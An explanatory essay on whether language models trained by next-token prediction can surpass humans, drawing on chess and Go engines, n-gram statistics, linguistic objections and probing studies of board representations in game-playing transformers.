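# Can learning from word statistics produce superhuman performance? The argument and the comparison with chess

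## The claim about word statistics and the comparison with chess

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people wrote. Some say such a program cannot become better than those people at anything that takes thought, because it learns only which words tend to follow which. Others point to chess and Go, where programs now beat every human. One of the Go programs, AlphaGo, began by studying human games.

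### How a language model learns

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In the longest stage of training, called next-token prediction, engineers run real text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that comes next in the text gets a higher probability.

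Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a medical example in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A hospital report describes a patient who has become confused and started to tremble, then gives the result of a blood test for ammonia. Suppose a model predicting the result gives "elevated" a probability of 70 percent and "normal" 20 percent, and spreads the rest over other words. The next word in the report is "normal". Training then shifts every parameter slightly, so that whatever favoured "elevated" has a little less influence next time.

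This is a form of imitation learning, which means training a system to reproduce the choices recorded in examples. Yudkowsky dislikes the word "imitation" for language models, as the title of his earlier post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, shows. The model has to predict a lab result that the doctor only had to copy down, and predicting it is harder.

Reinforcement learning needs no recorded choices. The system tries actions, receives a reward when they turn out well, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that were rewarded. Developers of language models now usually add reinforcement learning after next-token prediction, so current chatbots are generally not trained only by imitation.

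### The claim

The LessWrong forum post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capacities?* records a claim made in small talk at a housewarming party, that language models are bounded by human intelligence and knowledge because they learn from text that humans wrote. The post rejects the claim but explains the reasoning behind it. A program could predict human text by modelling the humans who wrote it, and it would then gain nothing by knowing more than they do. For example, nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it does not appear in the text, and a model can predict the text without it.

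David Cropley, a professor at the University of South Australia who studies creativity, calculated that language models have a maximum creativity of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which he equates with "the level of an average human" (University of South Australia, 2025). He reasons that a probable next word suits its context but is not new. Dolan (2025) also reports this reasoning in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*. To do better, Cropley says, a system would need to generate ideas "not tied to past statistical patterns". He derived the 0.25 from a definition of creativity and some theory about how models choose words, not from measurements of anything a model wrote.

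Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, developed a more careful version of the argument from a podcast conversation with the investor Martin Casado. In *Language models*, Misra (2025) imagines a model trained on pre-1915 physics and given unlimited computing power. He argues that it could refine Newtonian approximations and connect existing results in creative ways, but would never arrive at relativity, because that requires rejecting absolute time and building a new conceptual structure. Einstein gave up absolute time in 1905, so pre-1915 physics would already contain that step, but an earlier cut-off fixes the example. Misra concedes far more than Cropley does, since a model that connected existing results better than any physicist would exceed Cropley's cap but not Misra's.

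These statements often combine two complaints. The first is that a model learns co-occurrence statistics, which are counts of how often tokens appear together or in sequence, and these seem too shallow to support real skill. The second is that the model's source is human and therefore limited. Either complaint could be true without the other, since a program might learn shallow regularities from a brilliant source or deep ones from a mediocre source.

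Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the complaint about shallowness by arguing that programs that really do guess the next word from counts of which words follow the previous two or three have existed for a long time, and nobody mistakes their output for a person's. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the emphasis on next-token prediction a confusion of levels. Training sets the task of predicting tokens but doesn't specify what machinery the model develops to do it.

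### Chess and Go as a counterexample

Most chess engines, the programs that play chess, rely on search: they examine possible continuations before choosing a move. The number of continuations grows quickly. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, so there are 400 possible positions after one move each. Hong, in *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess*, uses the example of a 1956 game between Donald Byrne and Bobby Fischer that lasted 82 moves, counting both players' moves. With roughly 30 options a turn, there are about 30 to the power 82 possible games of that length, a number with 122 digits. An engine therefore looks only some way ahead, and the stronger ones also stop examining continuations that look bad.

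IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which none of its programmers could have done. In *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use it as a clear example of a machine outperforming its makers. Deep Blue did some of the same things its programmers did when they played, such as considering how the game might go, but much faster and more accurately. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a language model could likewise learn human patterns of reasoning and then carry them out with fewer errors.

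Google DeepMind's AlphaGo is the closer parallel. Before it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it learned from a large library of human games and from many games against itself. Its first networks learned to predict the next move in expert games. Another forum post, *Planning in LLMs*, points out that this is the same kind of target as predicting the next token in a text.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that AlphaGo's win was only suggestive, because AlphaGo might have applied human-level skill more consistently than any human does, without finding anything new. Some people discounted the win at the time because AlphaGo had learned from human games. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, said that it was not true artificial intelligence since it relied on learning from examples. DeepMind then built AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by self-play, without any human games, and within three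 days was stronger than the top human players.

Sceptics draw the opposite conclusion from the same games. The computer scientist Gaël Varoquaux argues that a system that learns by imitating people can hardly surpass them, and that AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, found new strategies because it learned from a reward for winning. Hong interviewed Chris Hay, an IBM engineer, after ChatGPT lost to a 1979 Atari chess program. Hay says that "Chess is a search problem", whereas a language model works from learned correlations between words.

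The sceptics are right on the narrow point that Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero do not show a pure imitator surpassing its source. Deep Blue was not an imitator, since its engineers built the search into it. AlphaGo first imitated people, but it then learned from its own games and searched while it played, and AlphaGo Zero did not imitate anyone. The economist Tom Cunningham thinks imitators can surpass people, but in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) he declines to count self-play as evidence for this, because a program that plays itself observes directly whether it has won.

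Game-playing programs refute two broader ideas: that a machine cannot be better than the people who made it, and that learned patterns are inherently second-rate. AlphaGo Zero's superhuman play relies on a network that learned which moves tend to work, and in that respect the network is as statistical as a language model. If something limits a language model, it must be the source of the patterns or what the program can do with them.

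Yudkowsky and Soares also make an argument that doesn't rely on games. It closely resembles Misra's thought experiment but reaches the opposite conclusion. They imagine a model trained only on texts up to 1601 that must predict each position of Mars that the astronomer Tycho Brahe will enter in his journal. Brahe never found the law behind his observations, but training would still strengthen any part of the model that computed how planets move, because it would improve the predictions.

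That establishes an incentive to find the law, but Misra can grant this and still deny that training would ever find it. The evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares cite in a footnote supports Misra's position, since models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in early 2025 that language models looked "not quite there yet". They softened this in a later note, after AI systems had begun to do new mathematics and to outperform human mathematicians in some ways.

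### How chess measures strength

Much of the evidence from chess comes as Elo ratings. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. If the first player's rating is higher by d points, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts one half. Equal players expect 0.5 each. For d = 200 the power of ten is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76. So the stronger player should collect about 76 points from 100 games, though draws may supply a good part of them.

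The formula is an approximation. For a gap of 200 points, it and the rating tables of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), both give 0.76. For a gap of 400 points, the formula gives 0.91 and the tables give 0.92, but ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports that the favourites scored 0.882 on average in 836 games with exactly that gap.

Comparing ratings from different pools of players is a worse mistake. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone in a league would change no prediction, and a rating has meaning only within the pool where a player earned it. FIDE describes its scale as arbitrary. The chess sites Lichess and chess.com use two different successors of the Elo system and have different pools of players. Lichess tells its users in *Chess rating systems* that ratings from different servers "can't be directly compared".

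Tests of language models add their own rating scales. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) had models play the Dragon 1 engine at fixed skill levels. It rated the lowest level at 250 and each further level 125 points higher, an estimate based on chess.com games. A model's rating is the number at which its expected total score equals its actual total. OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, was rated 758. Ratings based on few games also have a wide margin of error. By the paper's formula, the margin after 30 games against an equally strong opponent is about 124 points either way.

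The best language model scored 1149 on another benchmark in July 2026, according to *ChessBench* (2026), a commentary on the results by the language model Claude. The 391-point difference between this score and 758 does not measure progress, because the two scores come from different benchmarks. Neither score shows how the model would perform in a FIDE tournament.

### Four senses of "better than humans"

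Even with a sound measure, "better than humans" is ambiguous. Cunningham distinguishes four senses, each comparing a program's average squared error with a different human benchmark. Suppose three people estimate the heights of two towers, both 100 metres tall. Ann says 100 and 109, Ben says 109 and 100, and Cara says 97 for both. Averaging the squared errors over the two towers gives 40.5 each for Ann and Ben, and 9 for Cara. The last column of the table shows what changes if Cara instead says 103 for both.

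| Sense | Error the program must match or beat | Cara says 97 | Cara says 103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average of the three people's errors | 30 | 30 |
| Medium | The error of their averaged answer | 4 | 16 |
| Strong | The error of the best person | 9 | 9 |
| Super-strong | The error of whoever is best on each question | 0 | 0 |

A program that missed by 5 metres each time would have a squared error of 25, which would beat the average person but not meet any of the other standards. Either the medium or the strong sense can be the harder one to meet. If Cara guesses low, her errors partly cancel the others' and the averaged answer beats all three people. If she guesses high, everybody errs upward and she beats the averaged answer. The super-strong sense is the hardest to meet because it compares the program with the best person on each question. In this example, Ann is exactly right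 about one tower and Ben about the other.

People who argue about the ceiling often have different standards for "superhuman" in mind. Cropley caps language models at the level of an average human, which rules out everything above the weak sense. Cunningham thinks that imitation can easily reach the first three senses, by reducing noise and combining expertise, but that the super-strong sense needs something more. "Superhuman" without a qualifier means the strong sense, which is better than the best human at a stated task. Chess and Go programs are superhuman in this sense.

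The chess and Go programs that surpassed humans combined several components, and we cannot tell from a victory over a champion which one was responsible. Some of these components may have no counterpart in language. One commenter on *Planning in LLMs*, discussing a scheme to train one language model on another's feedback, objected that nothing in the teacher model corresponds to the Go game tree. Whether we can learn anything about language models from chess and Go therefore depends on which component made the programs better than humans and whether language models have it.

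## What counts of word sequences can predict

An n-gram model predicts the next token using only counts of what followed the last few tokens in a body of text. The complaint about word statistics describes such a model exactly, and it would be true of language models if they were just very large n-gram models.

### Building a model from counts

An n-gram is a run of n tokens. A model with n = 4 looks at the last three tokens, which are its context, and estimates the probability of a next token w as

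P(w | context) = count(context followed by w) / count(context)

For example, a corpus (body of text) might consist of three sentences, with whole words as tokens: "the cat chased the mouse", "the cat chased the dog" and "the dog chased the ball". The context "cat chased the" occurs twice, once before "mouse" and once before "dog", so each gets a probability of 1/2. After "dog chased the", "ball" gets a probability of 1.

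This formula fails even on simple examples. "The cat chased the ball" is a good sentence, but "ball" never follows "cat chased the" in the corpus, so the formula gives "ball" a probability of 0/2, or zero. The context "mouse chased the" never occurs in the corpus, so the formula divides zero by zero.

The usual remedy for an unseen context is back-off, which means dropping the oldest word and trying again. "Chased the" occurs three times, before "mouse", "dog" and "ball", so each gets 1/3. The model can now continue "the mouse chased the", but it is as likely to write "mouse" as "dog". Smoothing removes zero probabilities, most simply by adding one to every count. The corpus has six different words, so the probability of "ball" after "cat chased the" becomes (0 + 1)/(2 + 6), or 1/8. But "chased" also gets 1/8, even though "the cat chased the chased" is not English, because both words have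 a count of zero in that context.

### Why most contexts are new

A larger corpus helps less than one might expect because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 100,000^n sequences of n words, which is 10^10 pairs, 10^15 triples and 10^25 five-word sequences. A corpus of a trillion words contains at most a trillion sequences of any one length, so it can include at most one in ten trillion of the possible five-word sequences.

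Most of those sequences are gibberish, so a fairer calculation counts only plausible text. This calculation uses entropy, which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). The entropy of a source of text measures in bits how unpredictable each symbol is on average. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A source with an entropy of H bits per symbol produces roughly 2^(HN) different sequences of N symbols, if N is large and we ignore the very improbable ones. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon estimated that English has an entropy of about one bit per letter, given the preceding 100 letters or so. Ten words of English take up about 55 characters, so there are very roughly 2^55, or 36 million billion, plausible ten-word passages. A trillion-word corpus contains at most one in 36,000 of them.

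Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, indexed 360 billion tokens of text. For each token in new documents, they looked up the longest run of preceding tokens that occurred anywhere in the index. The median run was six tokens. An ordinary 5-gram model, which uses only the last four tokens, predicted the next token correctly 29 percent of the time. A model that always used the longest matching run was correct 47 percent of the time, and more than 75 percent where the run was 15 tokens or longer. It was good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names, but poor at recalling facts.

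Shortening the context makes the counts usable but discards information. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example "London is the biggest city in". A 3-gram model predicts the next word from "city in" alone, so it can't use "London", the one word that points to England.

### Objections from Chomsky to the stochastic parrot

In 1948, Shannon generated text from word statistics by hand. He copied a word from a random page of a book, turned to another page and read until he found that word again, then copied the word after it. He repeated this with each new word. Each word depended only on the one before it, yet one sample contains "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which Shannon thought not at all unreasonable. He went no further because the labour "becomes enormous at the next stage".

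Linguists at the time were also studying which words occur together, but for another purpose. Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings, an idea now called the distributional hypothesis. J. R. Firth made a similar point in 1957: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." In the three-sentence corpus, "cat" and "dog" both come before "chased", while "mouse", "dog" and "ball" all come after "chased the". A program that compared the surroundings of words could learn that "ball" is used like "mouse" and not like "chased", which the smoothed counts did not capture.

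Noam Chomsky attacked the statistical approach in *Syntactic Structures* (1957). He compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. He assumed that neither sentence had ever occurred in English, and argued that a statistical model would therefore rule out both equally, although any speaker can tell that only the first is grammatical. He also pointed out that English lets a speaker put any amount of material between words that depend on each other, such as "if" and "then", so no fixed number of preceding words is enough to determine what can come next.

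Both points are true of a table of counts, but the first is not true of a model that groups similar words. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira trained a small model of this kind on newspaper text, and it gave Chomsky's grammatical sentence about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one. The second point still holds for Pereira's model, which predicted each word from only the word before it.

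In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) raised a different objection. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning, which they define as the relation between language and something outside it, what the speaker intends to communicate. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages over an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one person's replies, and eventually cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It manages small talk, and when the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, it replies with generic praise. But when she is being chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it has nothing useful to offer, because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

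The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment can do more than an n-gram model, because it generalises across words that occur in similar contexts. They say that more text would not help it, so their objection is about what text contains, however cleverly a system learns from it. Even if they are right, this doesn't automatically limit performance, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov without knowing what a king was.

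One of Bender and Koller's conclusions about performance turned out to be wrong. They had GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, complete "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never produced eight. They argued that no pure language model could solve the problem. The year their paper appeared, OpenAI reported that GPT-3, which had learned only by next-token prediction, added two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples. GPT-3 may not have known what the numbers meant, but if so, we can't predict which tasks a model will fail from its not knowing the meaning. Bender and Koller also exempt systems trained on more than form, and they accept that programs accompanied by tests might supply a little of what is missing. Many current chatbots learn from images or from tests of the programs they write, so the argument does not apply to them in its original form.

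The best-known version of the charge is in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. In her lecture slides, Bender describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together linguistic forms from its vast training data", without reference to meaning. Unlike the octopus argument, this is partly a claim about how the model works. It describes Shannon with his book well, so we need to ask whether it also describes a neural network.

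### What a neural network does differently

An n-gram model stores a separate count for each sequence, while a neural network uses the same parameters to compute probabilities for every context. The network first turns each token into a list of numbers, and training tends to give similar lists to tokens that play similar roles. Training on "the cat chased the mouse" therefore also changes the network's predictions after "the dog chased the". The network can compute probabilities for any context that fits its maximum length, even one that has never occurred, and none of those probabilities is exactly zero.

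Training adjusts the parameters to lower the cross-entropy loss. For a text of T tokens w₁, w₂, …, this is

loss = −(1/T) Σ ln q(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all T tokens. In the hospital report about ammonia, the model gave "normal" a probability of 0.2, so that word contributed −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Had the model given it 0.5, the contribution would have been 0.69. A probability of zero for a word that does occur makes the loss infinite, which is why a plain n-gram model needs smoothing.

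On new text from the same source, the average loss has a useful property. If p stands for the true probabilities with which the source produces each next token, then

expected loss = H(p) + D(p, q)

H(p) is the entropy of the source, here per token, and no model can reduce it. D(p, q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero only when they are equal, so the best possible model is the one that matches the source. Suppose a source continues some context with "yes" 80 percent of the time and "no" 20 percent. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.500, compared with 0.545 at 0.9 and 0.693 at 0.5.

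On the training text itself, however, a model that memorises gets the lowest loss. Nearly every long context occurs only once in that text, so the model would do best by giving a probability of 1 to the token that followed it. Such a network really would be a table of counts with a very large n, and it would predict new text very badly. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, produced an example by training a network with 1.4 billion parameters on the same children's stories ten times. Its loss on the training stories kept falling while its loss on new stories rose. It also got worse at predicting from short contexts, apparently because it was using its capacity to memorise long ones. Whether a network learns anything general therefore depends not only on the loss formula but also on the amount of text, the size of the network and how training proceeds.

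### Two meanings of "the statistics of text"

The "statistics" in "it only learns the statistics of text" can mean either the corpus counts or the source distribution. The corpus counts are how often each sequence occurs in the training text. The source distribution is the set of probabilities with which whatever produced the text would continue any context, including contexts that have never come up.

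Arithmetic shows the difference between corpus counts and the source distribution. Suppose a corpus consists of correct sums but doesn't include "317 + 486 =". The counts for that context are all zero, and backing off to "486 =" or "=" gives a guess based on the answers to other sums. The source distribution gives 803 a probability of 1, because whoever wrote the corpus adds correctly. A model that matched the source distribution would have to add correctly, even though it would still be predicting only the statistics of text.

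The complaint is plausible if it is about corpus counts, because a program that knows only which short sequences occurred, and how often, cannot do unfamiliar sums or diagnose unfamiliar patients. But if it is about the source distribution, it tells us very little about what the model can do. That distribution can depend on anything that affects what people write, such as arithmetic, medicine or the position on a chess board, and researchers have tested models directly for the last of these. Whether learning from human writing imposes its own limit is a question about imitation, and it would arise even for a perfect predictor.

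None of this shows that real networks get anywhere near the source distribution. They might stay close to the counts.

### How much of a trained model the counts explain

Nguyen also tested this with two transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. One had 160 million parameters and learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The other had 1.4 billion parameters and learned from Wikipedia. Nguyen compared their predictions with several hundred rules based on counts from the same training text. Each rule used up to seven preceding tokens and could keep a token, drop it, or allow any token in its place. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed those words, and another counts what followed "the", any word, and "dog".

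For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the network's and checked whether the rule and the network had the same most likely token. The table also shows how often the network agreed with a single fixed rule, which uses the longest matching context of up to seven tokens.

| Share of tokens | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Network and fixed back-off rule agree | 57% | 44% |
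| Network and best-fitting rule agree | 79% | 68% |
| No match even with the best-fitting rule | 21% | 32% |
| Network predicts the actual next token | 70% | 55% |

The 79 and 68 percent figures are less impressive than they look, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the network's answer. Using the rules to predict the network would require knowing in advance which one to apply, and Nguyen calls the result a description rather than an explanation. The fixed rule is a fairer test of whether the network behaves like an n-gram model, and it misses 43 percent of the predictions on stories and 56 percent on Wikipedia.

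Even real agreement would not show that the network works by counting, because any good predictor of English gives "York" a high probability after "New", as a table of counts does. An average over tokens also hides which predictions take skill. In the hospital report, counts are enough to predict "to be" after "were found". Only the next word, the test result, requires medical knowledge, and it is one token among about twenty. A model could match the counts on 90 percent of tokens and be useful only because of its predictions on the other 10 percent.

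Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, followed models of up to 12 billion parameters through training, using more than 1,400 saved versions. They tried to predict the log-probability each model gave a word from the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. Early in training, these measures explained between 86 and 98 percent of the variation. That share then fell, most in the largest models, but never below 50 percent. The largest models began to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks late in training, while this share was falling.

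Other recent work also finds that larger models' predictions match the counts less closely. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared models' predictions with 5-gram scores from Wikipedia, and the correlation fell from 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, found that the models closest to n-gram statistics best predicted how long readers look at each word, so a model that improves at predicting text can get worse at predicting reading times.

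Transformers are not especially good at storing counts. They can represent any n-gram model in principle, but *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) found that simple counting methods learned n-gram models with arbitrary probabilities better than transformers did.

These results come from models far smaller than today's leading chatbots. Outsiders cannot repeat the counts for those chatbots because their developers do not publish the training text. In the models researchers could examine, word counts and similarity account for half or more of the variation in the probabilities, and the share falls as models grow.

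### Frequency and accuracy

Frequency also affects whether models get facts right, and this is better evidence for the sceptics. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found that one large model correctly answered about 25 percent of factual questions with around ten relevant training documents, and more than 55 percent of those with around ten thousand. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) gave trained models more documents, which contained updated facts. The strongest predictor of whether the models learned an update was how often its subject had appeared in the earlier training, and they never learned some updates about rare subjects.

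Depending on how often something appears in the training text isn't very damaging for recalling facts. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning, and people also remember best what they have met often. It is more damaging for arithmetic, because a procedure for adding works equally well on rare numbers. Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, found that the models they tested did much better on problems with numbers that were common in the training text. In some cases the gap between the most common tenth and the rarest tenth was more than 70 percentage points, so the models were not simply adding or multiplying.

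In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) show how such a dependence can arise and then weaken. They asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about 15 times the size of France, but the training text mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil only 67.3 million times, so a model that goes by frequency answers France. At each stage of training, they checked whether the frequency of each name, its position in the question, or the true values best predicted the models' answers.

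They first trained small models of 163 million parameters on ordinary text mixed with example comparisons. When comparisons made up 0.1 percent of the text, the models answered by frequency at first, then by position, and finally by the true values. With 0.01 percent or none, they kept answering by position. When the researchers evened out how often the names appeared, the models relied less on frequency and reached the correct answers sooner, so the frequencies were a cause of the early errors. Some of the late success could be memorization, since the models had seen the same countries compared in training. Even late in training, the models did better when the correct answer was the more frequent name.

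The same order appeared in OLMo-2, a family of openly published language models that learned from natural text without added comparisons. At the first available checkpoint of the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 variants of the task. These included eight of the nine variants that asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. When comparing country sizes, the models with 13 and 32 billion parameters eventually answered by true area. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never moved beyond answering by position, although their training text came from the same corpus.

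## What a model learns about chess by predicting moves

A chess game in standard notation is a short text, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6", and a language model can learn from millions of these texts the same way it learns from prose. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two models on 16 million games from the website Lichess and examined a random sample of 100 games that a model had played. By the tenth turn, the sequence of moves in every sampled game was one that never occurs in the training games, so a table of counts from those games would have no entry for it.

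An n-gram model would fall back on the last few moves, which contain very little information about the board. After "14. Qe2 h6", White's options depend on where all the pieces stand, which depends on all 28 moves so far. White can castle only if neither the king nor the rook involved has moved earlier in the game. Any move that would leave White's own king in check is illegal, even if the piece can normally move that way. A program that keeps finding legal moves in new games therefore has to work out the position or do something equivalent.

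*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), by Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues, proposed chess as a way to test whether language models track the situation a text describes. The moves of a chess game determine the position exactly, while ordinary prose comes with no exact record of the situation it describes. The researchers wrote each move as the square a piece leaves followed by the square it reaches, so they could stop after the first square and see where the model predicted the piece would go. The models appeared to keep track of the board, but they did not look for a representation of it inside the network.

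### Reading the board inside a network

A network passes the game through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a separate, much smaller program that receives only these numbers and has to identify what stands on one square of the board. Researchers train it on games for which they know the answer and test it on other games. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

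P = softmax(A · W)

For Karvonen's models, each chess square has its own probe. A is a list of 512 activations, and W is a table of 512 × 13 weights, with one column for each thing a square can hold (six kinds of white piece, six kinds of black piece, or nothing). Multiplying A by W gives 13 totals, which softmax turns into probabilities that add up to 1.

A successful probe can mislead in two ways. A powerful probe might compute the board itself from traces of the moves, so researchers keep probes small and also run them on a network with random parameters. The information might also be in the activations without affecting the output, so researchers alter the activations and check whether the predicted moves change to match.

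*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) did all of this for Othello, a simpler game than chess. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each new disc flips any opposing discs it traps in a straight line. The record of a game lists only the squares where players put discs, not the colours, and a disc can change colour several times. The researchers trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares players can fill, and gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board. In new games, the move it gave the highest probability was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training.

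To test whether the network had memorised sequences, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. The copy's error rate was still only 0.02 percent on sequences it had not been trained on. Other openings can lead to some of the same positions, but the network's input consists only of moves, so memorised sequences would not have helped.

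Linear probes at first misread more than 20 percent of the squares, not much better than the figure of about 27 percent on an untrained network. A probe with one extra layer misread only 1.7 percent, compared with 26.2 percent on the untrained network. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues found why the linear probes had done poorly. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Linear probes work when they are trained to detect whether a disc belongs to that player.

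Li and colleagues then altered the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per position. Without the alteration, it averaged 2.68 errors against the same legal moves, since it was still predicting moves for the real board. The method worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, and for which no collection of games could supply counts, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

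Random games are unusual training data, however, and cover far more kinds of position than games between people do. When Li and colleagues used about 140,000 championship games between people, the network chose illegal moves about 5 percent of the time, and the best probe misread 9.4 percent of the squares. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the Othello work with seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and recovered the board with up to 99 percent accuracy. But this result still left open whether a model can learn a board from the games of human players.

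### A model trained on human chess games

Karvonen suspected that the problem with the championship games was that there were too few of them. The 16 million Lichess games were about 120 times as many as in the larger of the two sources that Li and colleagues had combined. The models, with 25 and 50 million parameters, read the games one character at a time and were trained only to predict the next character. The larger model made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time. It won 70 percent of 5,000 games against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, which Karvonen rates at roughly 1300.

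Linear probes on the larger model identified the contents of a square correctly 99.6 percent of the time, compared with 74.7 percent on an untrained network. If errors on different squares were independent, the probes would get all 64 squares right in 0.996^64, or about 77 percent, of positions. Errors probably cluster, which would raise that figure, but the board they recover would probably still contain a mistake fairly often.

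The model uses this board to choose moves. Karvonen took positions in which the model was about to move a certain piece and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, without changing the text of the game. The model then behaved largely as if the piece were gone. Before the edit, only 40.5 percent of its moves were legal on a board without the piece, mostly because it often moved that piece. After it, 92 percent were legal. The edit also made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

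Karvonen also probed the model for the players' skill. The games came without the players' ratings, but a probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent on an untrained network. Estimating skill is useful for predicting moves, because weak and strong players often choose different moves in the same position.

At least for these small models, the results rule out the simplest version of the complaint about word statistics, which is that a model only stores a table of short sequences. Such a table contains no board from which someone could delete a pawn to change its moves. The models did learn from the statistics of the games, but "statistics" here means the distribution that the games came from, in which the position and the strength of the players affect the next move.

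### Strange positions and altered rules

A model could track the board and still make most of its good moves because the game resembles ones in its training data. When Karvonen began each game with 20 random moves, the larger model's win rate fell from 70 percent to 17 percent.

Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, noticed a similar weakness in GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that could play chess by continuing the text of a game. Many different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so Carlini gave the model chess puzzles with two histories, the real game and a legal but absurd sequence that ended in the same position. The model did only half as well with the absurd sequences. A conventional chess engine works from the board, so the history would affect its choice only through a few rules about repetition and castling.

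Carlini suggested two explanations. The absurd moves might garble the model's internal board, or they might lead it to predict bad moves, since players who throw pieces away early usually go on playing badly. Karvonen's experiments offer a test of the second explanation, though on a different model. Karvonen took the difference between the activations in strong and weak players' games as a direction for skill, and added it to the activations during play. The win rate rose only slightly in normal games, from 69.6 to 72.3 percent, but rose from 16.7 to 43.2 percent after random openings.

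The model regained about half of the lost wins without learning anything new. Much of its apparent weakness in strange positions came from predicting that the players were weak. The remaining half may reflect real difficulty with unfamiliar boards. This complicates any test of a model that imitates people, because such a model can play a poor move either when it cannot find a better one or when it predicts that a poor player would make that move.

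Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the move that Stockfish would choose in a given position, so it imitated an engine rather than people. They removed from its training data every position that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens. They then tested it on those positions and on stranger ones, including Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row before the game starts.

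| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56% |
| More pieces of one kind than a player starts with | 97% | 30% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96% | 23% |
| Two to four rooks and 3 to 15 knights against a lone king | 90% | 2% |

The rules carried over much better than the strategy. The model was never trained on positions with fifteen knights, but it usually moved them like knights. Its choice of moves got far worse, though. The Chess960 figure exaggerates the decline, because there are several good ways to start a game and a sensible move often differs from the one Stockfish ranks first. On puzzles with promoted pieces, where there is normally only one good move, the model solved 55 percent, compared with 59 percent of ordinary puzzles.

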